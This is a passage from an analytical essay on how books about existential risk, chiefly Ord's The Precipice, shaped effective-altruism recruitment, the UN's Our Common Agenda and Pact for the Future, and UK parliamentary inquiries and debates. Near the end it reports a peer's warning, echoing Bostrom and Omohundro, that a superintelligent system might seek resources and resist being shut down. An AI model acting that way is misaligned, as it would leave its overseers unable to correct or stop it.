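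Written works as a class still came behind organisations and people. Respondents listed the four things that had most increased their expected positive impact, and Open Philanthropy could match about 38 per cent of the 867 entries to a particular person, organisation, written work or discussion forum. The other entries included supportive families, medical school and a naturally open mind. Of the matched entries, roughly 40 per cent were organisations, 30 per cent were individuals whom respondents had dealt with directly, and 15 per cent were written works. Written works therefore made up about 6 per cent of all entries, or some 50.

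The categories combine books, papers and blogs, so nobody can separate the influence of *Superintelligence* from that of Bostrom's academic articles or talks about them. Most of the influences probably dated from 2015 to 2018. *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, was already available then, but *The Precipice* came out only about six months before the survey began, and the other two books hadn't yet been published.

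### What entrants can't report

Both surveys covered only people who stayed involved, so they left out anyone who read a book on extinction, found it absurd and avoided the subject afterwards. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its data were mainly about success stories. If a book attracts 20 people and drives away 15 who would otherwise have come by another route, a survey of entrants would include only the 20.

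How people reach a survey also affects its results. In 2024, 18.5 per cent of respondents to the effective altruism movement's survey came through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the share who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours from 15.8 to 11.5 per cent. Books have no mailing lists, so a reader who never subscribed to anything is unlikely to see the questionnaire. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey had reason to be careful in their answers, because they weren't anonymous to a funder that might one day consider their grant applications. Leaders of some organisations on that survey's list of influences had also advised on its design.

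People are likely to remember a striking book better than a dull email from the friend who recommended it. Even if they remembered both perfectly, an analyst would still have to decide which to credit. In one of Open Philanthropy's examples, a person takes a friend's casual advice to read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's online novel, loves it and ends up on the forum LessWrong. The analyst credited the novel, reasoning that anyone could have recommended it but only that novel could have had that effect. About 26 per cent of first contacts counted as personal under the strict definition, and 36 per cent under the loose one.

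Books can also influence people through other writers. Several respondents came in through the popular blog Wait But Why, whose post on superintelligence drew on the work of Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. These respondents count toward the blog in the tally, but the post might have been quite different, or might not have existed, without Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*.

### Recruiting a few influential people

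Many promoters of these books would say that a book can reach a tiny share of the population and still matter a great deal if it brings a handful of able people into a small field, and that public awareness was never the goal. Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly about its own survey. It thought the average respondent's career was so valuable that an influence on just five respondents was worth knowing about.

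A book can add influential people to the field even if it recruits few of its readers. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a book sells 100,000 copies and half the buyers read it. If one reader in 500 later takes a job in the field, that makes 100 people. Suppose also that each recruit has a one in 20 chance of reaching a position with real influence over policy or research. The chance that the book adds at least one such person is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of recruits who would not have entered the field without it.

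| Of the 100, would have entered anyway | Extra recruits | Chance of at least one extra influential person |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 92% |
| 80 | 20 | 64% |
| 95 | 5 | 23% |

Every row has the same sales and the same number of people who would sincerely tell a survey that the book had brought them in. The rows differ only in what those people would have done without the book. Open Philanthropy told its respondents that it would ask whether something else could have had the same effect, but people can only guess at the answer.

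The book may still have led people who would have entered anyway to come sooner, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. In the middle row, if those 80 people each came a year early and the 20 extra recruits each work for 20 years, the book adds 80 years of work from the early arrivals and 400 from the extra recruits. Under the same assumptions, the figures in the bottom row are 95 and 100 years.

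The number of jobs is a harder constraint. If the field has money for a fixed number of posts, a new recruit takes a place that another applicant would have filled, and the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. Recruits help most when a field is short of people and has money to spend, or when they bring something it lacks, such as experience in government.

So the argument is sound in principle, and it has some support because people in the field rank Bostrom's work highly. But it depends on finding able, persuadable readers who aren't already heading into the field.

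## The Precipice and the United Nations' Our Common Agenda

Of the four books, *The Precipice* has the best documented link to a public body. The United Nations named it as a source for *Our Common Agenda*, the September 2021 report in which Secretary-General António Guterres set out his plans for the organisation. Guterres wrote of existential risks and "long-termism", which Toby Ord had covered in the book 18 months earlier, and proposed new ways to represent people who haven't been born yet. But Ord had also advised the UN in person, and several of Guterres's proposals were much older than the book.

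### Five levels of policy uptake

Policy uptake can range from a listing in a bibliography to funding in a budget. The table shows five levels, using an invented popular book about flooding as an example.

| Level | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as a reference | A public body names the work among its sources | The book is in the bibliography of a government report |
| Quoted | Officials or their researchers repeat a claim and credit the author | The report gives the author's estimate of future flood losses |
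| Concept adopted | Officials use the idea in their own reasoning | Ministers start planning for "compound floods", the author's term |
| Proposal adopted | A body with the authority to decide agrees to something the work recommends | The cabinet agrees to appoint a national flood adviser |
| Measure funded | Someone pays for it | Parliament votes money for the adviser's salary and staff |

Officials can add a title to a bibliography without spending anything, while a salary uses money that other departments want. The levels therefore roughly indicate how seriously a public body took an idea, but not where it got the idea. If three earlier commissions had also recommended a flood adviser, the cabinet might have appointed one without any minister having heard of the book.

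A Secretary-General can reorganise some of his own staff, but the UN's 193 member states decide on most other changes and on the budget. A proposal in a Secretary-General's report therefore usually needs their agreement before it can take effect.

### What Guterres meant by "existential"

In September 2020, governments marking the UN's 75th anniversary asked Guterres to report within a year on how to meet current and future challenges. His report, *Our Common Agenda* (2021), has 131 numbered paragraphs on subjects from vaccines and taxation to outer space. The two parts closest in subject to Ord's book, "Solidarity with future generations" and "Addressing major risks", make up 13 of those paragraphs.

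The word "existential" occurs five times in the report, and its meaning varies.

| Paragraph | What Guterres applied the word to | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Large-scale disinformation | A very grave threat to society |
| 60 | Future threats that could be worse than COVID-19 | Unspecified |
| 97 | Nuclear weapons | Human extinction |
| 97 | Risks from technology, climate change and diseases that spread from animals | The top of a scale of severity |
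| 98 | Risks that the UN should define and identify | Left open |

Only the first use in paragraph 97 clearly fits Bostrom and Ord's definition. Guterres wrote there that human beings first became able to wipe themselves out when they developed nuclear weapons. The sentence could have come from *The Precipice*, which also dates the present period of danger from the first atomic test, in 1945, or from many other sources. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that a nuclear war might put an end to the human race, and campaigners for disarmament have repeated the warning ever since.

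Guterres used the term much more loosely in the passage on disinformation. He called the ability to spread disinformation and undermine established facts "an existential risk to humanity", but he didn't describe how it could wipe people out or permanently ruin their prospects. A misinformed public might refuse to cooperate with the response to an engineered pandemic. In that case the pandemic would be the existential risk, and disinformation, by making it harder to stop, would be what Ord calls a risk factor. "Existential risk", in the singular or plural, occurs only three times in the report, so an analyst who measured Ord's influence by counting the phrase would get a third of the total from this passage.

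Guterres called for work to better define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, but thought the UN should act without waiting for agreement on definitions. This makes sense for an organisation that has to prepare for emergencies, but it also means that officials adopted the vocabulary without its exact meaning. The passage does not mention the outcomes short of extinction that Bostrom's definition includes, such as permanent tyranny.

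"Long-termism" appears once in *Our Common Agenda*, in a sentence about a proposed Futures Lab, which Guterres hoped would help the UN and governments to "enhance long-termism, forward action and adaptability". Here the word means planning further ahead, the opposite of short-termism. People in business and government used it in this sense long before MacAskill proposed "longtermism" as the name of a moral view. Guterres did argue that people owe something to future generations, but he didn't give the long-run future the priority that MacAskill does.

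Guterres also had a shorter period in mind than Ord. The proposed envoy for future generations would represent people expected to be born over the coming century, and Guterres put the number expected to be born this century at 10.9 billion. Ord's argument depends on everyone who might ever live, possibly over millions of years. If the UN plans only to about 2100, the difference between a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone is much smaller than it is for Ord, because most of what he thinks extinction would destroy lies after that date.

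As with public opinion, the book's influence is better judged by whether officials adopted its distinctive ideas. Ord's best-known figure is his one in six estimate of existential risk, but Guterres gave no probability of extinction. Ord considers AI the greatest danger. Guterres mentioned regulating AI so that it is "aligned with shared global values" in a section on the internet and digital technology, while the section on major risks refers only to technological or scientific developments "gone awry".

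Ord and Guterres also differ on disease. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at about one in 10,000, compared with one in 30 for engineered ones. Guterres included a biological attack among the crises the UN should prepare for, but when he explained why extreme risks were growing, he cited diseases that spread from animals. That was an obvious choice in 2021, when most people thought COVID-19 had begun that way.

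*Our Common Agenda* is therefore a partial case of "concept adopted". Guterres accepted that some risks could end humanity and that the UN should prepare for them, but he didn't take up Ord's ranking of those risks or Ord's reason for thinking extinction uniquely bad.

### *The Precipice* in the list of references

The United Nations lists *The Precipice* in *Acknowledgments and selected references*, a separate document from the main report, which doesn't mention Ord or his book. The document lists 38 written contributions to the report and about 170 "other selected references", which include *The Precipice*. The UN warned that including a source didn't mean that it or Guterres endorsed the source. The document doesn't link sources to passages, so readers can't tell whether the drafters used Ord's book for a whole section, for one sentence or only as background.

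The other references include several trade books, such as Minouche Shafik's *What We Owe Each Other*, Jeremy Heimans and Henry Timms's *New Power* and Michiko Kakutani's *The Death of Truth*. A sentence in the report's paragraph on disinformation repeats, almost word for word, Kakutani's statement that people were losing faith in objectivity, and even in the idea of aspiring to the best available truth. No sentence in the report seems to follow *The Precipice* as closely, although all these books have the same status in the list.

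The drafters also had other sources for most of what they wrote about future generations. Seven other titles in the reference list mention future generations or fairness between generations, including a 2014 law article on giving future generations a voice and a 2016 paper in which the Mary Robinson Foundation argued for appointing guardians for them. Guterres's argument that protection against global risks is a public good, which no country can adequately provide alone, also had older sources. The economist Scott Barrett made a similar argument in *Why Cooperate?*, a 2007 book on the same list, using asteroid defence as an example.

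*The Precipice* seems to be the only book on the list that is mainly about existential risk. If the drafters took their language about existential risk from a book they listed, it was probably Ord's. But they also had the chance to learn it from Ord himself.

### Ord's contact with the UN

While preparing *Our Common Agenda*, the UN asked Ord to contribute as an outside expert. According to an account that effective altruists published soon after the report, he stressed that "future generations" doesn't just mean young people. He also urged international bodies to start work on threats worse than the pandemic, including existential risks.

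The report fits Ord's advice well on both points. Guterres distinguished today's young people from future generations and discussed the two groups in separate sections. He also called for preparing for threats that might be more extreme than the pandemic, or even existential. However, the people who described Ord's advice had already read the report, so they were more likely to mention points it included than points officials had ignored.

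Ord was also one of many advisers. The UN surveyed 1.5 million people for its anniversary, and a later online consultation produced more than 520 proposals from over 1,750 participants. The United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, helped run the consultations and submitted a paper on how the UN could understand, act for and represent future generations. Guterres arranged his own proposals on the subject similarly, with one group on understanding the future and another on representing the people who will live in it.

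Ord isn't listed among the 38 written contributors, but the UN describes the list as incomplete and also thanks people who contributed through discussions, presentations and research. His absence doesn't cast doubt on his role, since he may have given his advice in a meeting or a call.

In an online discussion of the report, one researcher said that he, Ord and others at institutes that study existential risk had been talking to people in the relevant parts of the UN for more than five years. That would put the first discussions in 2016 or earlier, about four years before *The Precipice* came out. He believed that Guterres had taken an active interest, but was unsure how much it was appropriate to say in public. Without notes of the meetings or an official's account, outsiders can't tell what the researchers asked for or whether anyone in the UN acted on it.

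Ord had also written for the UN under his own name. *Existential risks to humanity* (Ord, 2020) is a six-page contribution to the 2020 edition of the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report*. *Our Common Agenda* lists that edition among its references, so its drafters could have encountered his ideas there without reading *The Precipice*. On the scale of uptake, the contribution ranks at about "quoted", because a UN agency published the idea but credited it to him.

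The book may have helped Ord get both invitations. It came out in March 2020, officials were working on *Our Common Agenda* from that autumn, and the *Human Development Report* followed in December. An official looking for someone to write on extinction would find him more easily through a new, well-reviewed book than through several academic papers. If so, the book helped by making him better known, and the UN took his advice after meeting him. The earlier discussions suggest he might have been invited anyway.

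Lynch (2022) reported in *DevExplains*, an article for the development news site Devex, that Ord had advised the UN on its strategy for the future. But officials wanted to distance their work from effective altruism. They pointed out that the UN Charter already refers to succeeding generations and that hundreds of General Assembly resolutions echo that reference.

The article came out in December 2022, about six weeks after FTX went bankrupt, when officials had good reason to play down any connection with effective altruists. Their denials are therefore weaker evidence than they would have been a year earlier. But the documents they cited are verifiably older than the movement.

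Lynch also found two sources who disagreed about the influence of another book. A UN insider told him that some contributors to *Our Common Agenda* were inspired by *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about an agency that defends future generations. The insider called the novel the drafters' talisman. Another official replied that it had no influence on the main authors and that any similarities were coincidental. Both could be right if the "contributors" were junior staff or outside advisers. The disagreement shows how hard it is to establish what officials read, even only a year after publication.

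### Older roots of the proposals

Guterres cited the 1945 Charter, in which the UN's founders promised to save "succeeding generations" from war. He also cited the 1987 report in which Gro Harlem Brundtland's World Commission on Environment and Development warned that the living were rapidly closing off options for future generations.

In 1997 UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, adopted a declaration that comes closer to Ord's subject. Its member states wrote that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened", and that present generations should try to ensure the perpetuation of humankind. They were expressing concern about extinction in an official UN text five years before Bostrom published his definition of existential risk. Guterres proposed using UNESCO's text as the starting point for a new Declaration on Future Generations, which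 would set out governments' duties and let them compare their progress.

In 2013, Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, published a report called *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations*. Guterres said his proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations built on an earlier one by Ban.

The proposal to reuse the Trusteeship Council was also old. The UN created the council to supervise territories on their way to self-government and suspended its work in 1994, when the last of them, Palau, became independent. Earlier commissions, secretaries-general and some member states had suggested giving the council responsibility for shared resources such as the oceans and the atmosphere. Guterres suggested that it could also act on behalf of future generations.

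Some countries already had similar institutions. Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, and Wales has a commissioner for future generations. An official in 2021 could therefore have copied these examples without reading The Precipice or any other philosophy.

In *The Precipice*, Ord recommends exploring ways to represent future generations in national and international institutions. Guterres's proposals are compatible with this, but that is weak evidence that the book influenced them, because the UN had named older sources for the envoy, the declaration and the council. Ord's influence is more plausible in the section on major risks, where Guterres named no earlier UN report as the source of his ideas.

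That section contains two main proposals. One is a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report, which the UN would publish every five years with help from the Futures Lab and outside experts. The other is an Emergency Platform, a set of agreed procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, banks, companies and scientists in a global crisis. The platform would start automatically when a crisis was large enough, whatever its cause. Ord would probably welcome this flexibility, but the failures of the COVID-19 response were reason enough to propose it, and Guterres introduced both proposals as lessons from the pandemic.

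Ord wrote on Twitter that he had never imagined seeing so many proposals on future generations and existential risk in a single UN report. This makes it unlikely that he dictated the proposals to the drafters, although he may have advised them and hoped for much less.

### The Simon Institute's plan

After *Our Common Agenda* was published, organisations concerned about existential risk worked to get its proposals adopted. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI) is a Geneva nonprofit that tries to make international policy take more account of future generations. In its *SI OCA Plan*, SI (2022) counted 69 proposals in the report and judged 15 directly relevant to its aims. It prioritised seven that it thought both important and open to influence.

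By July 2022, ten months after Our Common Agenda came out, the institute (SI) was contributing to six of the seven proposals: the Summit of the Future, an advisory board of former leaders, the global risk report, a Global Digital Compact on the internet and AI, the Declaration on Future Generations and the special envoy. The seventh, a World Social Summit in 2025, was not far enough along for SI to do much. The plan includes a UN contact for each of the five projects that would feed into the Summit of the Future. SI said that in about four months it had become well connected to the staff in charge of several proposals.

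SI had access to the advisory board mainly through the United Nations University, a research organisation within the UN system, where an SI staff member was to work as a research fellow. The institute planned two papers and a briefing for the board, and a report on the safe governance of advanced AI. For the global risk report, it planned a paper on catastrophic and existential risks with the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council. That paper came out in 2023, with SI staff among its authors.

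The institute also intended to have academic centres, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, help write or review papers, and SI would advise them on making submissions to the UN. SI planned retreats, dinners with influential people and meetings with diplomats, with particular attention to countries in the global South. For publicity, the plan included only three blog posts, a page on SI's website and one podcast appearance, and it did not mention *The Precipice*.

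Here an insider network tried to influence specific wording by helping the officials who would draft it. SI wanted the Declaration on Future Generations to cover global catastrophic and existential risks, and to make clear that "future generations" included people born after 2100. Raising public awareness of existential risk would have been a very slow way to pursue such changes.

SI wrote the plan after *Our Common Agenda*, so the plan can't explain that report's wording. It is also mostly a list of intentions, and SI had reason to be optimistic about its opportunities because it needed donations and new staff. But the plan shows that people with detailed knowledge of the field were supplying text to UN staff while governments were still deciding what to do. If later UN documents resemble *The Precipice* more closely than the original report does, these contributions are at least as likely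 to be the reason as an official having read the book.

Quotations have the same problem. A 2024 paper from the United Nations University quotes Ord's one in six estimate, so uptake of his work reaches the level of "quoted". It is a research paper, so it doesn't commit the UN's leadership or any government to the figure. The estimate may have reached the paper directly from *The Precipice* or through researchers like those at SI, who already worked with the university.

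SI also discussed why governments had paid little attention to Ban's similar report of 2013. It thought they were too busy preparing the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. By contrast, the General Assembly authorised Guterres to take *Our Common Agenda* forward and consult governments on it. *The Precipice* came out between the two reports, but in that period governments also adopted the Goals, in 2015, and COVID-19 later disrupted every member state at once. If the pandemic had come in 2013, Ban's report might have received more attention, even without Ord's book.

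### From proposals to the 2024 Pact

The proposals then went to governments, which changed many of them. The table shows what happened to the proposals most relevant to future generations and global risks.

| Proposal in 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Summit of the Future | Adopted; took place in September 2024, a year later than planned |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Adopted at the summit, without legal force |
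| Special Envoy for Future Generations | Diluted; governments noted the proposal but didn't create the post |
| Emergency Platform | Diluted; governments asked Guterres to consider ways of improving the response to global shocks |
| Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report | A first Global Risk Report came out in 2025 |
| Futures Lab | Set up, but for planning over years rather than generations |
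| Trusteeship Council for future generations | Effectively dropped by December 2022 |

The Trusteeship Council proposal failed first. Giving the council a new purpose would probably have meant amending the UN Charter, which requires the approval of two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Lynch reported that the United States and other important members of the Security Council had effectively blocked the idea by the end of 2022. They feared that reopening the Charter would let governments demand many other changes.

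Some low- and middle-income countries suspected that the whole of Our Common Agenda was a way to rebrand existing programmes and distract from rich countries' failure to pay for climate action and development. Russia worried that a selected elite, rather than member states, would set the agenda for Guterres's summit. Governments also asked for more time, so the summit moved from 2023 to 2024.

At the summit, member states adopted the Pact for the Future and its two annexes, the Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact. Near the start of the Pact, they wrote that the world faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The Secretary-General and his staff had used this language in 2021, and three years later governments agreed to it. This is the strongest example of "concept adopted" in the UN record, although the governments didn't define the term, and SI and others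 had by then spent two years trying to preserve it.

In the Declaration, governments described future generations as those that don't yet exist, with no cut-off at the end of the century. SI had wanted this definition, but it is also the ordinary meaning of the words, and Guterres had already distinguished future generations from young people, so the institute can't confidently be credited with it. The Declaration counts as "proposal adopted", but the proposal's documented precursor is UNESCO's 1997 declaration.

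Guterres had wanted the Emergency Platform's procedures to start automatically in a large enough crisis. The Pact left out this automatic trigger, the proposal's most distinctive feature. Governments asked him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to "complex global shocks", within its existing powers and in consultation with them. Without the trigger, the UN could still improvise a response to an engineered pandemic, as it did with COVID-19.

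Guterres had more freedom over the Futures Lab and the risk report, because his own staff could do much of the work, but officials were still cautious about the long term. One told Lynch that the lab would plan five to ten years ahead, and others worried that futuristic branding could backfire. Planning ten years ahead is useful for anticipating a pandemic or a new weapon, but longtermism differs from ordinary contingency planning in its concern for the distant future.

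Richard Gowan, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, thought the team behind *Our Common Agenda* sincerely believed in a change of perspective, but he was much less convinced that most officials and diplomats had changed how they thought. He told Lynch that, with budgets shrinking and Russia at war in Ukraine, people found the long term a fascinating topic for a diplomatic dinner party but did not base their work on it.

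As of October 2026, the Pact and the Declaration are still political commitments that no court can enforce. Governments are due to review the Pact in 2028. When member states took note of the proposal for an envoy for future generations, they didn't fund the salary, staff or office the envoy would need. No UN spending has a documented connection to *The Precipice*, so on the available evidence the book hasn't reached the "measure funded" level.

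## Books and their authors in the UK Parliament

The UK Parliament publishes much more about its work than the UN did about *Our Common Agenda*, where the UN listed the sources but kept no public record of who had told the drafters what. Parliament's official report, Hansard, is a nearly complete transcript of debates, and parliamentary committees publish the evidence they receive and the names of the witnesses they question. Anyone can check whether a politician named a book, and can often find out who had been advising that politician.

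### Types of parliamentary record

A book's title can enter these records in several ways, and some are much easier than others.

| Record | Who decides what goes in | What a mention of a book shows |
|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | Anyone who answers a committee's call for evidence | Someone outside Parliament thought the book worth citing |
| Speech in Hansard | The MP or peer, often with help from staff or campaigners | The speaker thought it would help the argument |
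| Oral evidence | The committee picks the witnesses, who pick their own words | If the author is the witness, the committee wanted to hear from the author |
| Committee's report | The members, usually working from a draft by their staff | Members were willing to rely on the book in public |
| Government's reply | Ministers and civil servants | The government has taken a position on the idea |

Only the government's reply to a select committee's recommendations can commit the government to anything. Ministers normally answer each recommendation and are free to reject them all. On the scale of uptake applied to the UN, a book cited in a committee's footnote counts as "quoted" at most.

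Written evidence is the easiest record to misread. If a researcher cites a colleague's book in a submission, the title appears on Parliament's website even if no politician reads the submission. A Lords inquiry into extreme risks, described below, received 99 submissions.

### *Preparing for Extreme Risks*

In October 2020, seven months after *The Precipice* came out, the House of Lords appointed a committee of 12 peers to examine how the country assesses and plans for disasters. The committee published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), on 3 December 2021. COVID-19 was an obvious reason for the inquiry. In 2017 the government had estimated that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in Britain. The peer who opened the Lords debate on the report in January 2023 put the death toll at 211,000, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2023), a website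 that republishes Hansard.

The committee mentions neither Ord nor *The Precipice* in its summary or its first 96 paragraphs. In those pages, it defines extreme risk, describes how the government assesses risks and makes its main proposal for reform.

The committee's definition is much broader than Ord's subject. It covers any high-impact event that would damage many parts of society and stop the government from achieving its aims. The event could be regional and needn't kill anyone, since a large "loss of value" would be enough. Both human extinction and a solar storm that shut down the electricity grid for weeks would qualify. Members could have chosen a narrower category, since Whittlestone and Hobson's *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee* had offered them a classification of extreme risks that included global catastrophic and existential ones. The committee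 cited other people when explaining its own definition, including the chair of the National Preparedness Commission and a manufacturing research group at Warwick.

The committee also differed from Ord on the remedy. It built its report around resilience, which includes the ability to recover from a shock. Ord puts far more weight on prevention, because humanity by definition can't recover from an existential catastrophe. The committee wanted more prevention too, but mainly because it costs less than cleaning up afterwards.

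It came closer to Ord when it criticised the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified list of about 130 threats and hazards. Officials scored each one from one to five for likelihood and for impact, with each extra point representing a tenfold increase, and looked only two years ahead. Spread evenly over the century, Ord's one in 30 for engineered pandemics would be roughly one in 1,500 over two years, which makes the risk look negligible. A scale that stops at five can also give extinction the same impact score as a disaster a thousand times smaller.

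The committee found that this process neglected long-term risks and was biased against unlikely but severe events. Ord would surely agree, but the committee had heard similar complaints from people with no connection to him. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman, for example, pointed out that any given major disaster will probably not happen during a government's term, so governments have little incentive to prepare for it.

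### Members and witnesses from the risk institutes

Those pages don't mention the book, but people who study existential risk were closely involved in the inquiry. The committee included Martin Rees, who helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary and CSER research affiliate. Two CSER staff, Catherine Rhodes and Simon Beard, gave oral evidence, according to the centre's *Evidence to the House of Lords Inquiry into Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021).

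The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) confirms that Rees attended the session on 13 January 2021 at which Beard testified. The other witnesses that day came from Rolls-Royce, the *Financial Times* and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the centre's *House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee* (2021). Six weeks earlier, Rees was present when the committee questioned Piers Millett of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Ord and Bostrom worked. The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) shows that Millett appeared beside academics who specialise in more ordinary disasters.

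Including Millett's colleague Cassidy Nelson, the two institutes supplied at least four of the inquiry's 85 oral witnesses. The committee cited Beard and Millett on methods for thinking about the future, and quoted Nelson's statement that the technologies needed to engineer a biological weapon were "rapidly progressing". This is probably the passage in the opening chapters that most resembles *The Precipice*, but its footnote cites an answer Nelson gave in a hearing.

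This was proper, since the Lords tend to choose committee members who know the subject, and members declare their interests. But it makes it harder to tell how CSER's ideas reached the committee. If the committee repeated one of CSER's ideas, a witness might have persuaded the members, or Rees might have raised it with them over a year of meetings.

### The proposed office and the government's response

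The committee recommended creating an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, independent of ministers and headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would audit the government's preparations and publish its own assessments of them.

Six months earlier, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) had described how Britain could become more resilient to extreme risks. Nelson and Millett were among its 11 authors, as was Jess Whittlestone, who had co-written evidence to the committee. The committee's members therefore had ample opportunity to learn what Ord's group wanted. But in the paragraphs leading up to the recommendation, they attributed the case for an independent body to Spiegelhalter, the former minister Oliver Letwin, the chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association and a vice-chair of the National Preparedness Commission. Banks and other large companies have also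 employed chief risk officers for decades, so any resemblance between the two reports would be weak evidence that the committee drew on *Future Proof*.

The government had begun to change its approach before either report appeared. In the March 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, ministers promised a national resilience strategy and a re-examination of how they assessed risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, an outside paper advising the government, welcomes the review's commitment to prepare for "low probability, catastrophic-impact events". It also gives Ord's one in six estimate, citing *The Precipice*.

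Ministers accepted part of what the committee wanted. In the Resilience Framework of December 2022, they created a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament an annual statement on risks. Officials also began assessing accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two. But ministers didn't set up the independent office, which witnesses had wanted mainly so that it could criticise departments in public. A head of resilience who works for the Cabinet Office can coordinate departments but is badly placed to criticise them publicly.

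The pandemic was enough to explain all of these changes, and no public document connects any of them to Ord's book. Ord's personal influence is harder to rule out. According to his biography in *Future Proof*, he had advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Government Office for Science and the Cabinet Office, which ran the risk assessment. The biography doesn't date or describe this advice. If he pressed officials to take extreme risks seriously before March 2021, he could have contributed to the Integrated Review without any record of it in Parliament.

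### Authors with access to Parliament

Rees wrote popular books on this subject long before Ord. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. He became a peer in 2005, around the time he became president of the Royal Society, and co-founded CSER several years later. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records him telling the Lords that the country was "still in denial about a whole raft of newly emergent mega-threats".

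It is hard to say whether peers who took up that warning were responding to him as a popular author, as the founder of a research centre or as a colleague they had known for years. His books may have helped him explain the subject, but he would very probably have sat in the Lords without them, because the presidency of the Royal Society is the kind of post that leads to a peerage.

Letwin also published a book for general readers in March 2020, the same month as *The Precipice*. *Apocalypse How?* describes what would happen if Britain's electricity and communications networks failed. The committee quoted him repeatedly the following year, but he had been a senior cabinet minister, so it had good reason to invite him even without the book.

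Ord had no such position and reached officials partly through the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Its chief executive, Angus Mercer, had been a policy adviser in a Secretary of State's office and knew how departments worked. The think tank introduced Ord as the author of *The Precipice* both in *Future Proof* and in an article in which Ord and Dannreuther proposed an international network to study why some countries had been better prepared for COVID-19. As with his invitations from the UN, the book may have helped him get meetings with officials who never read it.

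Another channel to politicians was the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Cambridge students with links to CSER started it around the end of 2017, more than two years before *The Precipice* came out. They had been studying how other countries, such as Finland, represent people not yet born. All-party parliamentary groups are informal clubs of MPs and peers with a shared interest. They cannot summon witnesses or demand a reply from ministers, and outside organisations often provide their staff. Sam Hilton, who co-wrote *Future Proof*, later worked for the group. Researchers could use the group to meet sympathetic politicians regularly, whether or not the public had heard of existential risk.

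### Searching Hansard for the books

No one seems to have published a full count of how often MPs and peers have named the four books or their authors. Anyone attempting one would have to discard many irrelevant results, because the obvious search terms are as ambiguous in Hansard as on Google.

| Search term | Likely errors |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | Finds debates about the technology in which nobody mentions Bostrom's book |
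| "Precipice" | Finds any speech about a country or an industry on the edge of disaster |
| "Toby Ord" | Reliable, but misses a speaker who refers only to "an Oxford philosopher" |
| "MacAskill" | Finds Kenny MacAskill, an MP from 2019 to 2024, and Kristen MacAskill, an engineer who gave evidence to the Lords committee |
| "Bostrom" or "Yudkowsky" | Few false results, but misses misspellings |
| "What We Owe the Future" or "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" | Few false results, but misses shortened or garbled titles |
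| "Existential" | Finds threats to pubs, farms and political parties |

Searching parliamentary speeches for the word "existential" returns irrelevant results and misses relevant speeches. An MP who calls a tax rise an existential threat to village pubs means that the pubs might close. Some speakers discuss the end of humanity without using the word. Rees spoke of "mega-threats", and Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who opened a debate on AI in January 2026, called superintelligence an "extinction threat". An analyst would also need to search for "extinction", "catastrophe" and "superintelligent", and then read each speech.

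Even a careful search can't identify the source of an idea that a speaker doesn't credit. On 29 January 2026, in a debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Strasburger warned that a superintelligent system might learn to seek resources and protection from shutdown, as Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence*. Strasburger also warned of a repressive regime that could last for generations, close to one of the outcomes in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. He named Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but not Bostrom.

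Strasburger could have learned these ideas from Bostrom's book, a briefing or a newspaper. Bostrom wasn't the first to have them. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", which Strasburger also feared, and in 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote about machines that resist being switched off.

### Debates on superintelligence, 2025–2026

Within five months of the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Parliament held at least three short debates on the danger the book describes, all of which ended without a vote. These debates make that winter a good test of whether politicians would cite a recent bestseller.

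| Debate | Opened by | Outside help the opener acknowledged | Popular books the opener named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025, Commons | Iqbal Mohamed, independent | The campaign group PauseAI and an author called Axiom | *Driven to Extinction* |
| 8 January 2026, Lords | Lord Fairfax, Conservative | The campaign group ControlAI | *The Silicon Idol* |
| 29 January 2026, Lords | Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, Labour | ControlAI | None |

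In the two Lords debates, members made 22 speeches and two ministers replied. None of them named any of the four books or their authors.

The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025) shows that Mohamed named *Driven to Extinction*, a book about extinction from superintelligence, because its author had helped him prepare. The mention is evidence of personal contact, but a researcher who counted titles in Hansard might take it as evidence that MPs had read the book.

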